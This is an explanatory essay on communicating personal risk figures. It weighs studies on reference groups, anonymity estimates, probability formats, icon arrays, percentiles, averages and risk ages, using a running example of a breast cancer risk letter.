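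If the clinic's check covered women aged 40 to 74, the clinic could tell both women: "Of 100 women aged 40 to 74 whose mammograms give this result, about 2 will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years." The smoker's letter could read: "Of 100 men aged 58 who smoke, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. This figure does not account for your blood pressure or cholesterol." Knowing what the figure leaves out, he can ask his doctor about it.

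### "People like you"

Many writers would shorten the description of the group to "people like you". *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), a review of how doctors communicate the risk of broken bones, recommends statements of the form "X out of 100 people like you", partly because they specify a reference class. This wording is better than a bare percentage because it makes clear that the figure comes from a group, but the reader has no way to know how the people in that group are like her.

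The calculators that Nguyen reviews use different groups for "women like you". FRAX, the most widely used, takes into account age, sex, body mass index, seven yes-or-no factors such as smoking and a parent's hip fracture, and, optionally, bone density. The Garvan calculator also counts falls and the number of earlier fractures. A woman of 68 who fell twice last year would naturally assume that "women like you" means women who have had falls. That is true of Garvan, but the FRAX group includes women who never fall, so its estimate may be too low for her.

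Readers also doubt that they belong to the group. Marshall, Wolfe and McKevitt (2018), in *‘People like you?’*, interviewed 24 people with high blood pressure in south London and showed them an example chart of the risk of heart disease and stroke. All but one appeared to understand the statistics, but many did not identify with the people the chart described. Some thought it ignored things that mattered in their own case, and some thought no two people are similar enough for such a figure to mean anything. Others placed themselves in one part of the fraction, as in "I'd be one of *those* ones", and no longer treated the figure as a chance.

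Participants describing risk in their own terms usually compared themselves with partners, siblings and friends of about the same age. Marshall and colleagues suggest that comparison with peers could be more meaningful than "100 people like you". It may well be, but there are no data on heart attacks among a particular man's friends, and ranking him against other men his age doesn't show how likely he is to have one. The study was small and included nobody under 50, so it is better evidence of what objections people have than of how common those objections are.

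*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (Vromans, Pauws and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing the group more closely helps. The experiment asked 141 Dutch people who had had cancer to imagine a diagnosis of advanced colon cancer and read about four side effects of chemotherapy. For two of the side effects, the risk referred to "people". For the other two, it referred to a narrower group, such as men "like you" aged 65 to 69 with advanced colon cancer. The frequencies were the same in both versions, 10 or 40 out of 100, so any difference came from the description. Half the participants saw these numbers with a verbal label, "common" or "very common", and half saw only the label.

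The tailored description made the information feel more relevant, by about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but it did not bring people's estimates of their own risk any closer to the number they had read. Those who read "10 out of 100" put their own chance at 34% on average with the general description and 33% with the tailored one. With labels alone, the tailored description made the estimates worse, raising the average for "common" from 65% to 70%. Vromans and colleagues suggest that people may take a personalised label too personally.

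The 34% needs explaining, since the participants had the correct figure in front of them. They had to estimate their own chance, and most had already experienced at least one of the side effects during treatment. Someone whose feet went numb during an earlier course of chemotherapy may have good reason to expect more than a 10% risk of it happening again. Some of the answers counted as inaccurate could therefore reflect a sensible judgement that the figure described the wrong group. The tailored wording also combined "like you" with a list of traits, so the result doesn't show which of the two made it feel relevant.

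Another approach is to describe a person instead of a group. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports surveys that showed people a risk figure with a short description of someone who might face it. To test how strongly the description influenced readers, the researchers deliberately mismatched some pairs, putting a very high percentage beside a person whom most readers would expect to be at low risk. The paper recommends using descriptions that include age and existing health conditions to give a figure context. The same details belong in the description of a group.

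People may forget a carefully worded risk figure but remember the group it refers to. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* describes a 45-year-old woman who, when trying to recall her result, remembered "women who have the same test result as you" but was unsure whether the number was 5%, 5 out of 7, or something to do with seven years. This is only one reader, but her recall gives some hope that naming the group is worth the extra words.

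I would replace "people like you" with the traits themselves, or at least add the traits to the phrase, as in "100 men like you in age and smoking".

### Who could have written this post?

A small group makes a disease score less certain, whereas a privacy score is based on the size of the group itself. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied how to present AI estimates of the chance that someone could identify the writer of an anonymous post. The estimate starts from what privacy researchers call *k*, the number of people who fit the personal details in the post. If a post reveals only that its writer is a woman in the United States, *k* is about 170 million. If it also mentions that she plays tennis, *k* falls to about 11 million, and her age, her state and the court where she plays would reduce it much further.

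If *k* people in a population fit a post, a stranger who knows nothing else and picks one of them at random has a 1 in *k* chance of picking the writer. The chance therefore depends on the population. Suppose a 22-year-old tennis player in Arkansas writes a post that fits 2,000 people in the United States. A stranger searching the whole country has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing correctly. If her employer suspects that one of its 300 staff wrote the post, she may be the only one who fits. A former boyfriend might recognise the story however many people fit.

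Krsek and colleagues showed 44 American Reddit users comic strips in which a character checks a draft post with such a tool, and asked them to write what happened next. Each participant responded to three strips. The character became more aware of the risk in 98 of the 132 responses, and reacted drastically in 25, for example by not posting or by leaving Reddit.

Seven participants misdescribed the risk and five misunderstood what the tool did, all with designs that displayed numbers. One read *k* = 100 as a 100% chance that the post would be tied to the character's workplace. Another took 100 to be the highest risk score. Both read the scale backwards. A larger *k* means more people fit the post, which makes the writer harder to find.

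Another participant read *k* = 20 as a 1 in 20 chance of being identified and imagined the character feeling relieved. The arithmetic is right for a stranger who guesses blindly among the 20, though Krsek and colleagues treat it as a misreading. The relief is the mistake, because a determined person can look up 20 people one at a time. The display may also have been partly at fault. The participant quoted it as matching "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide", which, if the quotation is accurate, describes a group of about 400 million.

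One of the designs gave separate risks for different kinds of reader, such as people and organisations the writer knows. Participants found these categories abstract, and many wanted to know how anyone could use the details against the character. For a *k* of 20, the study recommends telling users that their details "could narrow your identity down to 20 people", followed by a label of moderate risk. This is much clearer than "*k* = 20", but it omits which population the 20 people come from and who is searching, and it would be a poor guide for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

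Following the four steps might produce a longer message: "About 20 people in the United States fit the details in this post. Someone who knows you, or knows where you work, would have far fewer people to consider." The study's participants didn't see this wording and were writing about invented characters, so we don't know whether it would prevent the misreadings.

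## Choosing numbers, words and pictures

Once a clinic has decided which women its figure describes, it can still present the figure in several ways. It could write an estimate of 2.0% as 2%, 2 in 100, 20 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, call the outcome "common", or show the risk in a picture. These formats describe the same risk, but some make it seem larger to readers, and some are easier to remember. Researchers have been comparing such formats for decades, and a large review now grades the evidence for many of the differences.

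### How the review grades evidence

The Making Numbers Meaningful project collected experiments, published up to 2020, that gave members of the public the same health figures in two or more formats and measured the effect. It found 316 articles about probabilities. Two of the project's papers cover people reading one probability at a time, as they do with a risk score. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers whether people can find, remember and compare numbers and calculate with them. *Part 2* covers how large the number seems, what people intend to do about it, whether they trust it and which format they like.

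The Making Numbers Meaningful systematic review split each study into findings, each covering one comparison of formats on one outcome, instead of giving the study a single verdict. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that tests percentages, bar charts and icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected number coloured. If the study measures what people remember, which treatment they think works best and which one they would choose, it yields nine findings, because it compares three pairs of formats on three outcomes.

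Two experts then scored each finding for credibility from 1 to 10. They considered the sample size, the statistics and whether the two formats differed in anything besides format. Findings that scored 4 or less did not count. The reviewers graded the rest as a group:

- **Strong:** the findings largely agree, and at least some of them scored 7 or more.
- **Moderate:** the findings largely agree but are only moderately credible, or they are more credible but agree less well.
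- **Weak:** there is one highly credible finding, or a group of moderately credible ones that agree only in part.
- **Insufficient:** there is too little credible evidence, or the findings contradict each other.

These grades are easy to misread. A "strong" finding can rest on two experiments, and a "weak" one on a single large, careful experiment that nobody has repeated. The summary tables give no effect sizes, so a strong finding may concern a small difference. There can also be strong evidence that two formats have the same effect, whereas "insufficient" means there is too little evidence to tell.

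The reviewers rated the evidence for many comparisons insufficient, partly because they combined findings only when they shared a task, a pair of formats and an outcome. Part 1 has 218 findings from 99 articles, but few match on all three. Where several do match, they often disagree. Eleven findings compare numbers with graphics for finding or remembering a probability. In some, people did better with a bar chart or an icon array, in others they did better with a table of numbers, and the rest showed no difference. Some articles did not make clear whether participants could still see the number when they answered, so the reviewers had to treat reading and remembering as one outcome. Another 15 findings conflict on whether showing the population average changes how large a person's own risk seems.

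### Percentages, rates and "1 in X"

People perceive a risk as larger in the 1-in-X format, such as "1 in 50", than as a percentage or a rate per 100. This is the clearest result about numbers, with 16 of 22 findings showing the effect, six showing no difference and none showing the reverse. There is moderate evidence that the format also makes people more willing to act.

The review's example of this effect contains a misprint. The table in Part 2 presents 1 in 10 and 1% as equal, but 1 in 10 is ten times as large, so readers ought to find it more worrying. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give the correct pair, 1 in 100 and 1%. The next row of the review's table has the same error, equating a 1% chance with a 10 in 100 chance. Anyone who copies examples from the review into a style guide should check the arithmetic first.

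A second problem with the 1-in-X format is that its number falls as the risk rises. If a woman's estimate goes up from 2.0% to 2.5%, her letter would change from "1 in 50" to "1 in 40", and she could easily think her risk had fallen. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence that the format makes two probabilities hard to compare as weak, so Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker overstate it when they make this claim without qualification. Two good experiments found that people were better at picking the larger risk from rates with the same denominator than from 1-in-X, but two others found no difference, and in one of those two people did better with 1-in-X than with percentages.

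Percentages and rates per 100, by contrast, seem equally large to readers. The review grades this evidence as strong. Five of the six findings showed no significant difference, and the sixth compared rates in a paragraph with percentages in a table, so the layout may explain its result. The summary table extends the conclusion to worry, but none of these experiments measured worry. A woman who reads "2 in 100" will probably think her risk is about as large as if she had read "2%".

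Nguyen makes a stronger claim, that rates out of 100 people are consistently easier to understand than percentages, and calls these rates natural frequencies. The reviewers use that term only for a series of counts from one group of patients that helps people work out what a test result means. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have a disease, 9 of those 10 test positive, and so do 90 of the 990 without it. A reader can see that only 9 of the 99 women who test positive are ill, which is much harder to work out from three percentages. Someone reading a letter that reports one risk doesn't have to work this out. Experiments conflict on whether percentages or rates make a single probability easier to find or remember.

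The better reason to write "2 of 100 women" is that a rate has to mention people, so the writer is more likely to say which people. The patients who misunderstood their doctor about Prozac show why readers need to know this. The writer can also add "(2%)" for readers who are used to percentages.

Two risks in the same letter should share a denominator. The review finds at least moderate evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. "20 in 1,000, compared with 13 in 1,000" is therefore better than "2 in 100, compared with 13 in 1,000", even though "2 in 100" is simpler on its own.

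### Decimals and ranges

Software can easily print a risk as 2.04%, but in one large experiment people remembered percentages best as whole numbers, and less well with each added decimal place, up to three. They also trusted figures with no decimals or one decimal more than longer ones, and they perceived a risk as larger when the figure was longer. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for the effect on memory as weak because it comes from that single experiment.

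Another reason to drop the decimals is statistical uncertainty. If a clinic found 20 cancers among 1,000 women with this score, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The 4 in 2.04% is therefore meaningless, and even 2.0% is more precise than the count supports. For risks well below 1%, the writer can keep whole numbers by using a larger denominator, for example 4 in 1,000 instead of 0.4%.

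Weak evidence from three findings suggests that readers do slightly worse with a range alone than with a single figure. In the most credible of the three, some people saw a single percentage and others saw a range and had to report its highest value. The second group had a harder question as well as a harder format, so the experiment probably overstates the disadvantage of a range.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing a range makes a risk seem larger. Five of 12 findings showed that people perceived more risk or worried more when they saw the uncertainty, and the others showed no difference. In one experiment, a wide interval raised the perceived risk and made the estimate seem less credible, while a narrow one did neither. Some loss of credibility may be appropriate, since an estimate with a wide interval deserves less trust.

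A letter that needs a range can give the single figure first, as in "about 2 in 100, though it could be as low as 1 or as high as 3". This gives the reader one number to remember. The review includes no direct test of this wording.

### Words such as "common"

European drug regulators use official words to describe how often side effects occur. "Common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but patients who read that headache is a common side effect tend to think it much more likely than that. All 12 findings that compared the official words with the numbers they stand for were highly credible, and in all of them the words made people perceive more risk, worry more or both.

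*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review that combined ten randomised trials, also found that the usual verbal descriptions consistently led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. The two reviews probably share some trials, so they are not fully independent. The overestimates can be very large. In the Dutch experiment described earlier, people who read only "common" put their own chance at 65% or more when the researchers meant 10%.

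One experiment found that verbal descriptions made small probabilities seem larger and large ones seem smaller, so neither a writer nor a chatbot that turns a patient's score into "unlikely" can correct for the effect by choosing a milder word. Labels such as "abnormal" also seem to amplify people's reactions.

Words also affect what people plan to do. In eight of ten findings, a verbal description changed people's intentions more than the number did, for instance by putting them off a drug. The closing summary of Part 2 lists "using numbers instead of verbal probability terms" among the changes that increase action, but the detailed results and their table both support the opposite.

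The wording around a number can affect how people judge a risk. People tend to think a disease is more likely when told that 10% of patients get it than when told that 90% do not, though only four of the eight relevant findings show this. Giving both figures, as in "about 2 will and about 98 will not", avoids favoring one. Stories about individual patients also make what happened to them seem more likely. A letter about a 2 in 100 risk should not include the story of a woman who was one of the 2 unless it also includes 49 stories of women who were not, to match the odds.

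### What readers make of "50% lower"

A writer can also describe a risk only by comparing it with another. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested what readers do with such a figure by working with the BBC to publish two versions of a real news story in March 2019. The story reported that people who ate more mushrooms were less likely to have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. One version gave absolute risks: about 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions a week were diagnosed with it, compared with 19 in 100 who ate fewer than one. The other gave only the relative risk, a 50% lower chance.

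A link at the end of the story led to a survey, which 1,093 readers completed. Farmer and colleagues asked some of them to repeat the figures they had read, and others to convert the figures to the form that their version had left out. For example, some people who had read "50%" had to estimate how many in 100 were affected in each group.

| | People who ate few mushrooms (true figure 19 in 100) | People who ate many (true figure 9 in 100) |
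|---|---|---|
| Read the absolute risks: median answer | 19 | 9 |
| Read the absolute risks: average error | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Read only "50%": median answer | 17 | 9 |
| Read only "50%": average error | 16.1 | 9.4 |

The median answers of the readers who saw only "50%" were surprisingly close to right, given that the story didn't include enough information to calculate the answer. But about 97% of these readers gave wrong estimates, and the median was close because their errors went in different directions. Of the 189 readers, 30 put the risk higher for people who ate more mushrooms, although it was lower in the story. Farmer and colleagues warn that even the median might be far off for a rare disease.

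The comparison of errors mostly shows that people remember a number better than they guess one, which is unsurprising. On average, readers rated both versions of the story as equally interesting and equally easy to understand. Only readers who first had to estimate the absolute risks rated the relative version as harder to understand. Readers did not notice that the most important number, the absolute risk, was missing until they were asked to estimate it.

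The experiment had a more realistic setting than most, since people were reading the news and did not know about the study until the end. But the readers who took part were not typical, as their average age was 52 and four in five had a degree. The BBC site also showed the absolute version by default and could assign the relative version only to readers whose browser settings allowed it, so the two groups may have differed slightly in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

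Giving the baseline beside the relative risk does not solve the problem either. Farmer and colleagues cite an older study in which patients received both figures, and only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit of a medicine. The writer should do the arithmetic and give both absolute risks. A relative risk on its own can be defensible when the risk is small, the harm is severe and the precaution is easy, as with wearing a seat belt, but an AI risk score rarely comes with such a simple precaution.

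### Pictures

An icon array for a 2% risk has 100 small icons, two of them in a different colour. The review found strong evidence that people remember the number better if the icons look like people than if they are plain blocks. Only two experiments support this, but both are highly credible and their results agree. The shape of the icons makes no difference to how large the risk seems.

Showing the 98 unaffected figures matters more. When a picture shows only the affected people, readers perceive the risk as larger, and in one good experiment they also remembered it less well. The review grades the effect on perceived risk as strong, which looks generous by its own rules because only five of the ten findings showed it, though those five were the more credible ones. The effect probably occurs because two coloured figures alone on a page don't show how many people were unaffected.

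Grouping the coloured figures together also helps. Scattering them at random to show that nobody knows who will be affected hardly changes how large the risk seems, and it makes it harder to see which of two arrays shows the higher risk. Interactive pictures have not clearly helped readers. In one experiment, people learned less from a spinner they could turn than from a still icon array beside a rate.

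The benefit of adding an icon array to a number is less certain than the popularity of arrays suggests. Replacing a percentage with an array makes the risk seem somewhat smaller, while adding an array to a rate such as "2 in 100" doesn't change how large the risk seems. Nguyen believes that adding arrays to numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people who are very poor with numbers. However, the five findings in Part 1 on reading or recalling a single probability conflict. People did better with the array in two, the same in two and worse in one. A writer can reasonably include an array, but should keep the number beside it.

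A newer trial shows how badly people can read an icon array. Keels, Babicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Risk Communication for Lynch Syndrome*, studied a hereditary condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. In summer 2025 they recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed answers from 1,041 of them. Half saw two icon arrays side by side, one showing the general population's lifetime risk of 4% and the other the 61% risk for people with Lynch syndrome. The other half saw the arrays one at a time and then together, which the researchers hoped would take less mental effort.

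The order made no difference. Both groups estimated the risk for people with Lynch syndrome at about 60 to 61% on average, which is almost exactly right. But they estimated the risk for the general population at 47% and 50%, about 12 times the figure in the picture. Before seeing any picture, participants had estimated their own lifetime risk of bowel cancer at 48% on average, so the array seems to have hardly changed their estimates.

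Keels and colleagues conclude that icon arrays are "reliable and robust for conveying risk". The result for the general population does not support that, and no group received the numbers without a picture, so the trial can't show whether arrays helped. The answers may also be unreliable. A third of the participants reported having had cancer, although their average age was 35, and half reported having had a genetic test. Careless clicking would also produce an average near 50% with a wide spread. Still, the trial is a reason to test small percentages separately, because people who read 61% correctly may misread 4%.

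Pictures don't stop people from reading a risk the way they want to. In *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays* (2026), people who already leaned towards one of two treatments interpreted icon arrays showing the risk of death in that treatment's favour. They distorted the arrays about as much as other information about the treatments.

### What people like and what they understand

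Hospitals often choose a format by showing patients several and asking which they like. The review had poor evidence on preferences and could not establish that people consistently prefer any format for numbers or any type of graphic. They do mostly prefer numbers, with or without words, to words alone. Numbers also serve them better, but people do not always prefer what works best for them.

In *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia*, Swirska, London and colleagues (2026) asked two people with dementia, four family carers and six health professionals how clinics should explain the risk that someone with dementia will need urgent psychiatric care. The participants looked at several charts in online workshops. They liked bar charts and pie charts, and liked a doughnut chart with the percentage in the middle best. They found icon arrays confusing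 and hard to tell apart. One participant with dementia said, "Bar graphs are easiest, I think".

The researchers put a doughnut chart in the leaflet they designed with the group, but did not test whether people read the charts correctly. A slice for 2% would take up about 7 degrees of the circle and a slice for 3% about 11, so a reader could hardly tell them apart without the printed number. Bar charts have a drawback too, since people in two experiments perceived a risk as larger when they saw it in a bar chart than in an icon array. The workshops are good evidence that some people find icon arrays unpleasant to read, which a clinic for people with dementia should take seriously, but they don't show that doughnut charts work better.

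In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 858 people in the UK, mostly pregnant women and mothers, to see childbirth risks in one of seven formats: arrays of 10 or 100 people, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts, or words. They tested understanding by asking participants to pick the larger of two risks. Participants later saw all seven formats and chose their favourite.

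The array of 100 people was the most popular format, preferred by 36% of all participants. People who saw it also picked the larger risk most often, 97.5% of the time, though the lead over the next-best format, at 95.8%, is small enough to be chance. But when the two risks were 2 in 100 and 4 in 100, only 2% of people got the answer wrong with 100 figures, compared with 15% with 10 figures. That makes sense, because 2 in 100 is only a fifth of one figure in an array of 10.

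Preference was a poor guide for the participants who were worst with numbers. Those who answered none or only two of the four arithmetic questions correctly tended to prefer the array of 10 people but did better with the array of 100. The study included few such people, and 86% of its participants had been to university. Even so, the result suggests that asking less numerate readers which format they prefer may be a poor way to choose one for them.

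Asking people whether they understand has the same weakness, as the BBC readers who were happy with "50% lower" show. Preferences are most useful for choosing between formats that people have already shown they can read equally well. They can also rule out a format, since a chart people refuse to look at will not help them, however well it does in an experiment.

### The same 2.0% in four wordings

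The clinic in the running example has checked its scores on women aged 40 to 74, and the women of 42 and 62 have the same estimate. Both could receive this sentence:

> Of 100 women aged 40 to 74 whose mammograms give this result, about 2 will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years, and about 98 will not.

Beneath the sentence, the clinic could print ten rows of ten human figures, with the first two coloured and the other 98 grey. The sentence uses whole numbers, states both outcomes and gives the reader a number she can repeat to her family. The picture probably won't change how large the risk seems to her, but it lets her check the sentence by counting.

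A worse letter might read, "Your risk of breast cancer in the next five years is 1 in 50." The figure is correct, but either woman would probably feel more at risk than if she had read "2 in 100", and might be more likely to ask for extra tests just because of the wording. If next year's letter gave her risk as 1 in 60, she might also think it had risen, because 60 is larger than 50, when it had actually fallen to about 1.7%.

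Another poor version would be "Breast cancer is common among women with this result." A 2% risk counts as common on the European scale for side effects, but neither woman has any reason to know that scale, and either might well conclude that she will probably get cancer. She could not correct the mistake by rereading, because the letter contains no number.

The clinic could also write "Your risk is about 1.5 times that of women in the average-risk group," which is the 2.0% estimate divided by the 1.3% observed in that group in the published Clairity results. A woman who believes that about 10 in 100 women in that group develop breast cancer within five years would conclude that her own risk is 15 in 100, more than seven times the real estimate. One who believes that it is 1 in 1,000 would conclude that her risk is 1.5 in 1,000 and might skip her next mammogram. Both would have multiplied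 correctly, and both would probably tell the clinic that the letter was easy to understand.

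## Percentiles, averages and risk ages

A woman can understand that about 2 in 100 women with her result will develop breast cancer and still not know whether that is high. In a Dutch experiment published in 2022, 74% of about 1,750 people wanted to see the average for comparison, whatever their own risk turned out to be, and 7% never wanted to see it.

A writer can help someone interpret her risk score by adding the average, a percentile or a risk age. Each compares her with other people, so the same risk can seem like good or bad news depending on who those people are.

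### The same risk, above and below average

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, from measures such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. In *Age and Sex-Specific Percentiles of 30-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the equations to 8,686 Americans aged 30 to 59 who did not have the disease. They estimated each person's risk over the next 30 years, then ranked women and men separately at each age.

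At 45, the median risk was 9.9% for women and 16.2% for men. Suppose a woman and a man, both 45, each have a thirty-year risk of 13%.

| Who | Compared with | Median risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Women of 45 | 9.9% | Above average |
| The man | Men of 45 | 16.2% | Below average |
| Either of them | All adults aged 30 to 59 | 13.1% | Average |

If the equations are accurate, about 13 of every 100 people with either result will develop cardiovascular disease, and 87 will not. The woman gets a warning while the man gets reassurance, although he has as much reason to look after his heart. If both had a risk of 14.7%, she would be at the 75th percentile for her age and sex, and he would still be below the median for his.

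The gap can be much wider. *Improving patient risk communication* (2018) used an older set of equations to rank Americans' ten-year risk against that of people of the same age, sex and race. A risk of 7.0% put a white woman of 55 at the 95th percentile and a Black man of 55 at the 20th. A letter could truthfully tell the woman that her risk is higher than that of 95% of her peers, even though 93 in 100 people with that risk would not get the disease in those ten years.

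Percentiles can also make small differences look large, because the difference in risk between two percentiles depends on how widely risks are spread within the group. Among women of 45, moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile adds about 5 cases per 100 over thirty years. But if risks in a group are spread evenly between 1.0% and 2.0%, a person at the 90th percentile has a risk of about 1.9% and a person at the 50th has about 1.5%, a difference of only 4 in 1,000.

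Even "people your age" needs a definition. Krishnan and colleagues ranked people against everyone within five years of their age, so a 45-year-old's peers are 40 to 50. Their sample starts at 30, so a 30-year-old has no younger peers. Because risk rises with age, her rank will probably look slightly better than it should.

### The case for ranking people against their peers

Sadiya Khan, the senior author of the PREVENT study, argues that people find it hard to picture their health thirty years from now, and that comparing them with others of the same age makes their risk easier to relate to. She notes that we already use percentiles for school tests and children's growth charts. In Northwestern University's *This calculator helps you forecast your heart health like retirement savings*, she says she hopes a patient at the 90th percentile will take it as a "wake-up call". She also suggests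 that the 75th percentile might be a threshold for closer attention, because doctors already treat it as a warning sign on coronary calcium scans, which measure deposits in the heart's arteries.

Khan's team has also found that about one in seven young American adults with a low ten-year risk have a high thirty-year risk. This is a good argument for telling people their thirty-year risk, but it doesn't show that they need a percentile as well.

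Other specialists gave mixed reactions in TCTMD's *Online Calculator Allows Young Adults to See How Their 30-Year CV Risk*. Martha Gulati, a cardiologist, liked the percentiles because many patients don't understand a percentage such as 5% over ten years. Erica Spatz, who wrote an editorial about the study, thought that peer comparison might help but needs testing with patients. Jenny Doust, an Australian researcher who has studied risk calculators, called the study "very dubious". She objected that the models behind thirty-year estimates ignore the treatment people receive during those years and can overestimate disease in the young. She argued that doctors don't need a risk estimate to recommend exercise and a good diet, because they should recommend them to everybody. Khan replied that some patients ask for their long-term risk, and that in practice doctors don't push lifestyle changes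 as much as they should.

Doust's objection applies to any thirty-year score, with or without a percentile. The growth-chart analogy has a separate weakness. Most children on a growth chart are growing normally, so being in the middle is good, but the middle of the PREVENT ranking for men of 45 is a 16% risk of cardiovascular disease. A man at the 40th percentile would learn that his risk is lower than that of most men his age and might see no reason to change anything. Half of any group is below its median risk, however unhealthy the group is. And if all the smokers in the group quit, many of them would lower their risk without improving their rank.

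Krishnan and colleagues avoid the worst of this by displaying the percentile next to the absolute risk in their online tool. They call for studies of whether the percentile improves decisions and don't claim that it does.

### What people do with an average

In 1997, the American psychologist William Klein reported that people were influenced more by how their risk compared with other people's than by the risk itself. Harris, Sparks and Raats tried several times to reproduce this in Britain with one of Klein's experimental methods and failed, as they report in *Theoretical and applied issues in the provision of information*. After reviewing other attempts, they concluded that the findings were inconsistent but gave some evidence for a much weaker claim, that people respond to comparisons as well as to absolute risk.

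A comparison can matter more when someone is deciding on a treatment. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2007), in *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*, asked 249 women visiting a hospital cafeteria to imagine that they had a 6% risk of breast cancer over five years. A pill would reduce the risk to 3%, but would cause hot flushes in most women, cataracts in 1 to 2%, and a stroke or heart attack in fewer than 1%. The researchers told some women that 6% was twice the average for their age, and the others that it was half.

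The pill's benefits and harms were the same for both groups. But the women who believed their risk was above average were more likely to say they would take it (an average rating of 2.79 against 2.23), and they rated the reduction in risk as more significant (3.15 against 2.73).

This result doesn't show whether the comparison alarmed one group or reassured the other. *If I'm Better Than You, Then I'm OK* (Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2004) described a version with 504 women in four groups. All imagined a 6% risk. Three groups were told that the average was 3%, 6% or 12%, and the fourth wasn't told the average. Only the women who thought they were above average reacted differently, with more worry and more interest in the pill. The women who weren't told the average responded much like those who were average or below. Despite the titles, the comparison seems to have alarmed women more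 than it reassured them. The two papers probably aren't independent evidence, because two of the four groups would contain about 250 women, almost exactly the number in the 2007 paper.

Fagerlin and colleagues were designing a decision aid for tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. They left out the average woman's risk because they thought that a woman should weigh the drug's benefits against its harms, and that other women's risks have no bearing on either.

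The bioethicist Peter Schwartz thinks this was a mistake. His best argument, in *Comparative Risk*, is that a woman who isn't told the average will guess it, and will probably guess wrong. In one study he cites, women put their lifetime chance of breast cancer at 43% on average, when it was actually 13%. Someone who believes breast cancer is that common could easily take a 6% risk to be low. The 2004 experiment offers some support for his argument, since women who got no average may have behaved like women below average because they assumed they were.

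Schwartz also argues that we can't tell whether a woman's reaction to a comparison is rational, so we should treat information as "innocent until proven guilty". This is less convincing, because the pill experiment is some evidence against telling people the average. The comparison changed how women felt about a pill whose effects were the same for all of them. Schwartz accepts that comparisons sometimes mislead, and imagines a man who demands a screening test because his risk of a cancer is twice the average, when the average is 1 in 1,000,000. He would be much less likely to make this mistake if his doctor had told him both absolute risks.

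In the 2022 Dutch experiment, however, seeing an average risk alongside their own made no difference to how likely people thought a side effect was, how frightening they found it, or whether they would accept the treatment. Participants imagined three treatments and read that their personal risk of a side effect was 38%, 25% or 17%. Some saw only their own risk, while others also saw an average that was 10 to 20 percentage points higher or lower.

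The comparison did affect people's estimates of their own risk, but in an unexpected direction. In two of the three scenarios, people whose risk was above average gave lower estimates than the other groups did, although the correct figure was still on the page. They may have been mixing the two numbers together. The effect was tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in answers. The researchers suggest that people may react more strongly to comparisons about getting a disease, which the earlier studies tested, than to comparisons about side effects.

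*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, the large review described in the previous section, draws no conclusion about how averages affect perceived risk because its findings are mixed. Seven of the 15 showed an effect. In three of the most credible, telling people that they were above average made the risk seem larger or more worrying. In another, adding labels such as "much higher than average" made it seem smaller. In the review's three findings about what people intend to do, the average made no difference. A writer can justify including an average because it corrects a wrong guess, but shouldn't count on it to motivate anyone.

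### Percentiles in genetic reports

Percentiles are tempting for DNA-based polygenic scores because the raw total means nothing until it is compared with other people's. *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* (Brockman, Petronio and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nine existing reports and found no standard approach. Four gave an absolute risk, two a percentile, one an odds ratio (a relative measure similar to "2.6 times the average"), one a statistical score, and one no number at all.

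Brockman and colleagues designed their own report for coronary artery disease and interviewed ten adults about it. The report placed a percentile, an odds ratio and a category such as "average risk" on a bell curve of the population's scores. People recognized and understood the percentiles and verbal categories best, but the odds ratios confused them. One person thought that 1.1 meant about twice somebody else's risk, and another couldn't tell whether 0.4 was a high number. The team removed the odds ratio from the final version.

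People can recognize a percentile without knowing what it implies, though. One participant said that being in the 56th percentile "doesn't really mean a lot to me" without the graph. Another took the height of the bell curve to show the amount of risk, which would make the average person seem to be in the most danger. The first participant also wanted to know how much healthier habits would help, and wondered whether all that effort would lower the risk by only "1 percentile". The participant couldn't find out from the report, because it didn't include a personal absolute risk.

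For *Development and evaluation of patient-centred polygenic risk score reports for glaucoma screening*, Hollitt, Hassall and colleagues interviewed 12 people over 50 about reports on glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The participants said that absolute risk helped them most. They preferred a pictograph, then a pie chart, and liked the bell curve least.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Brockman's participants found percentiles easier than odds ratios, but we don't know how percentiles would have compared with "12 in 100". Both studies relied mainly on interviews, with ten and twelve participants, so neither can show how many patients would read such a report correctly.

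### Risk ages

A risk age is a probability expressed as an age. The software estimates a person's risk, then looks up the age at which someone of the same sex with healthy blood pressure, cholesterol and so on would have that risk.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has a 4% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a woman with healthy values doesn't reach 4% until 58. The first woman's heart age is then 58. If the designers had used typical values instead of healthy ones, the woman she is compared with might reach 4% at 53, and her heart age would be 53 even though her own risk was the same.

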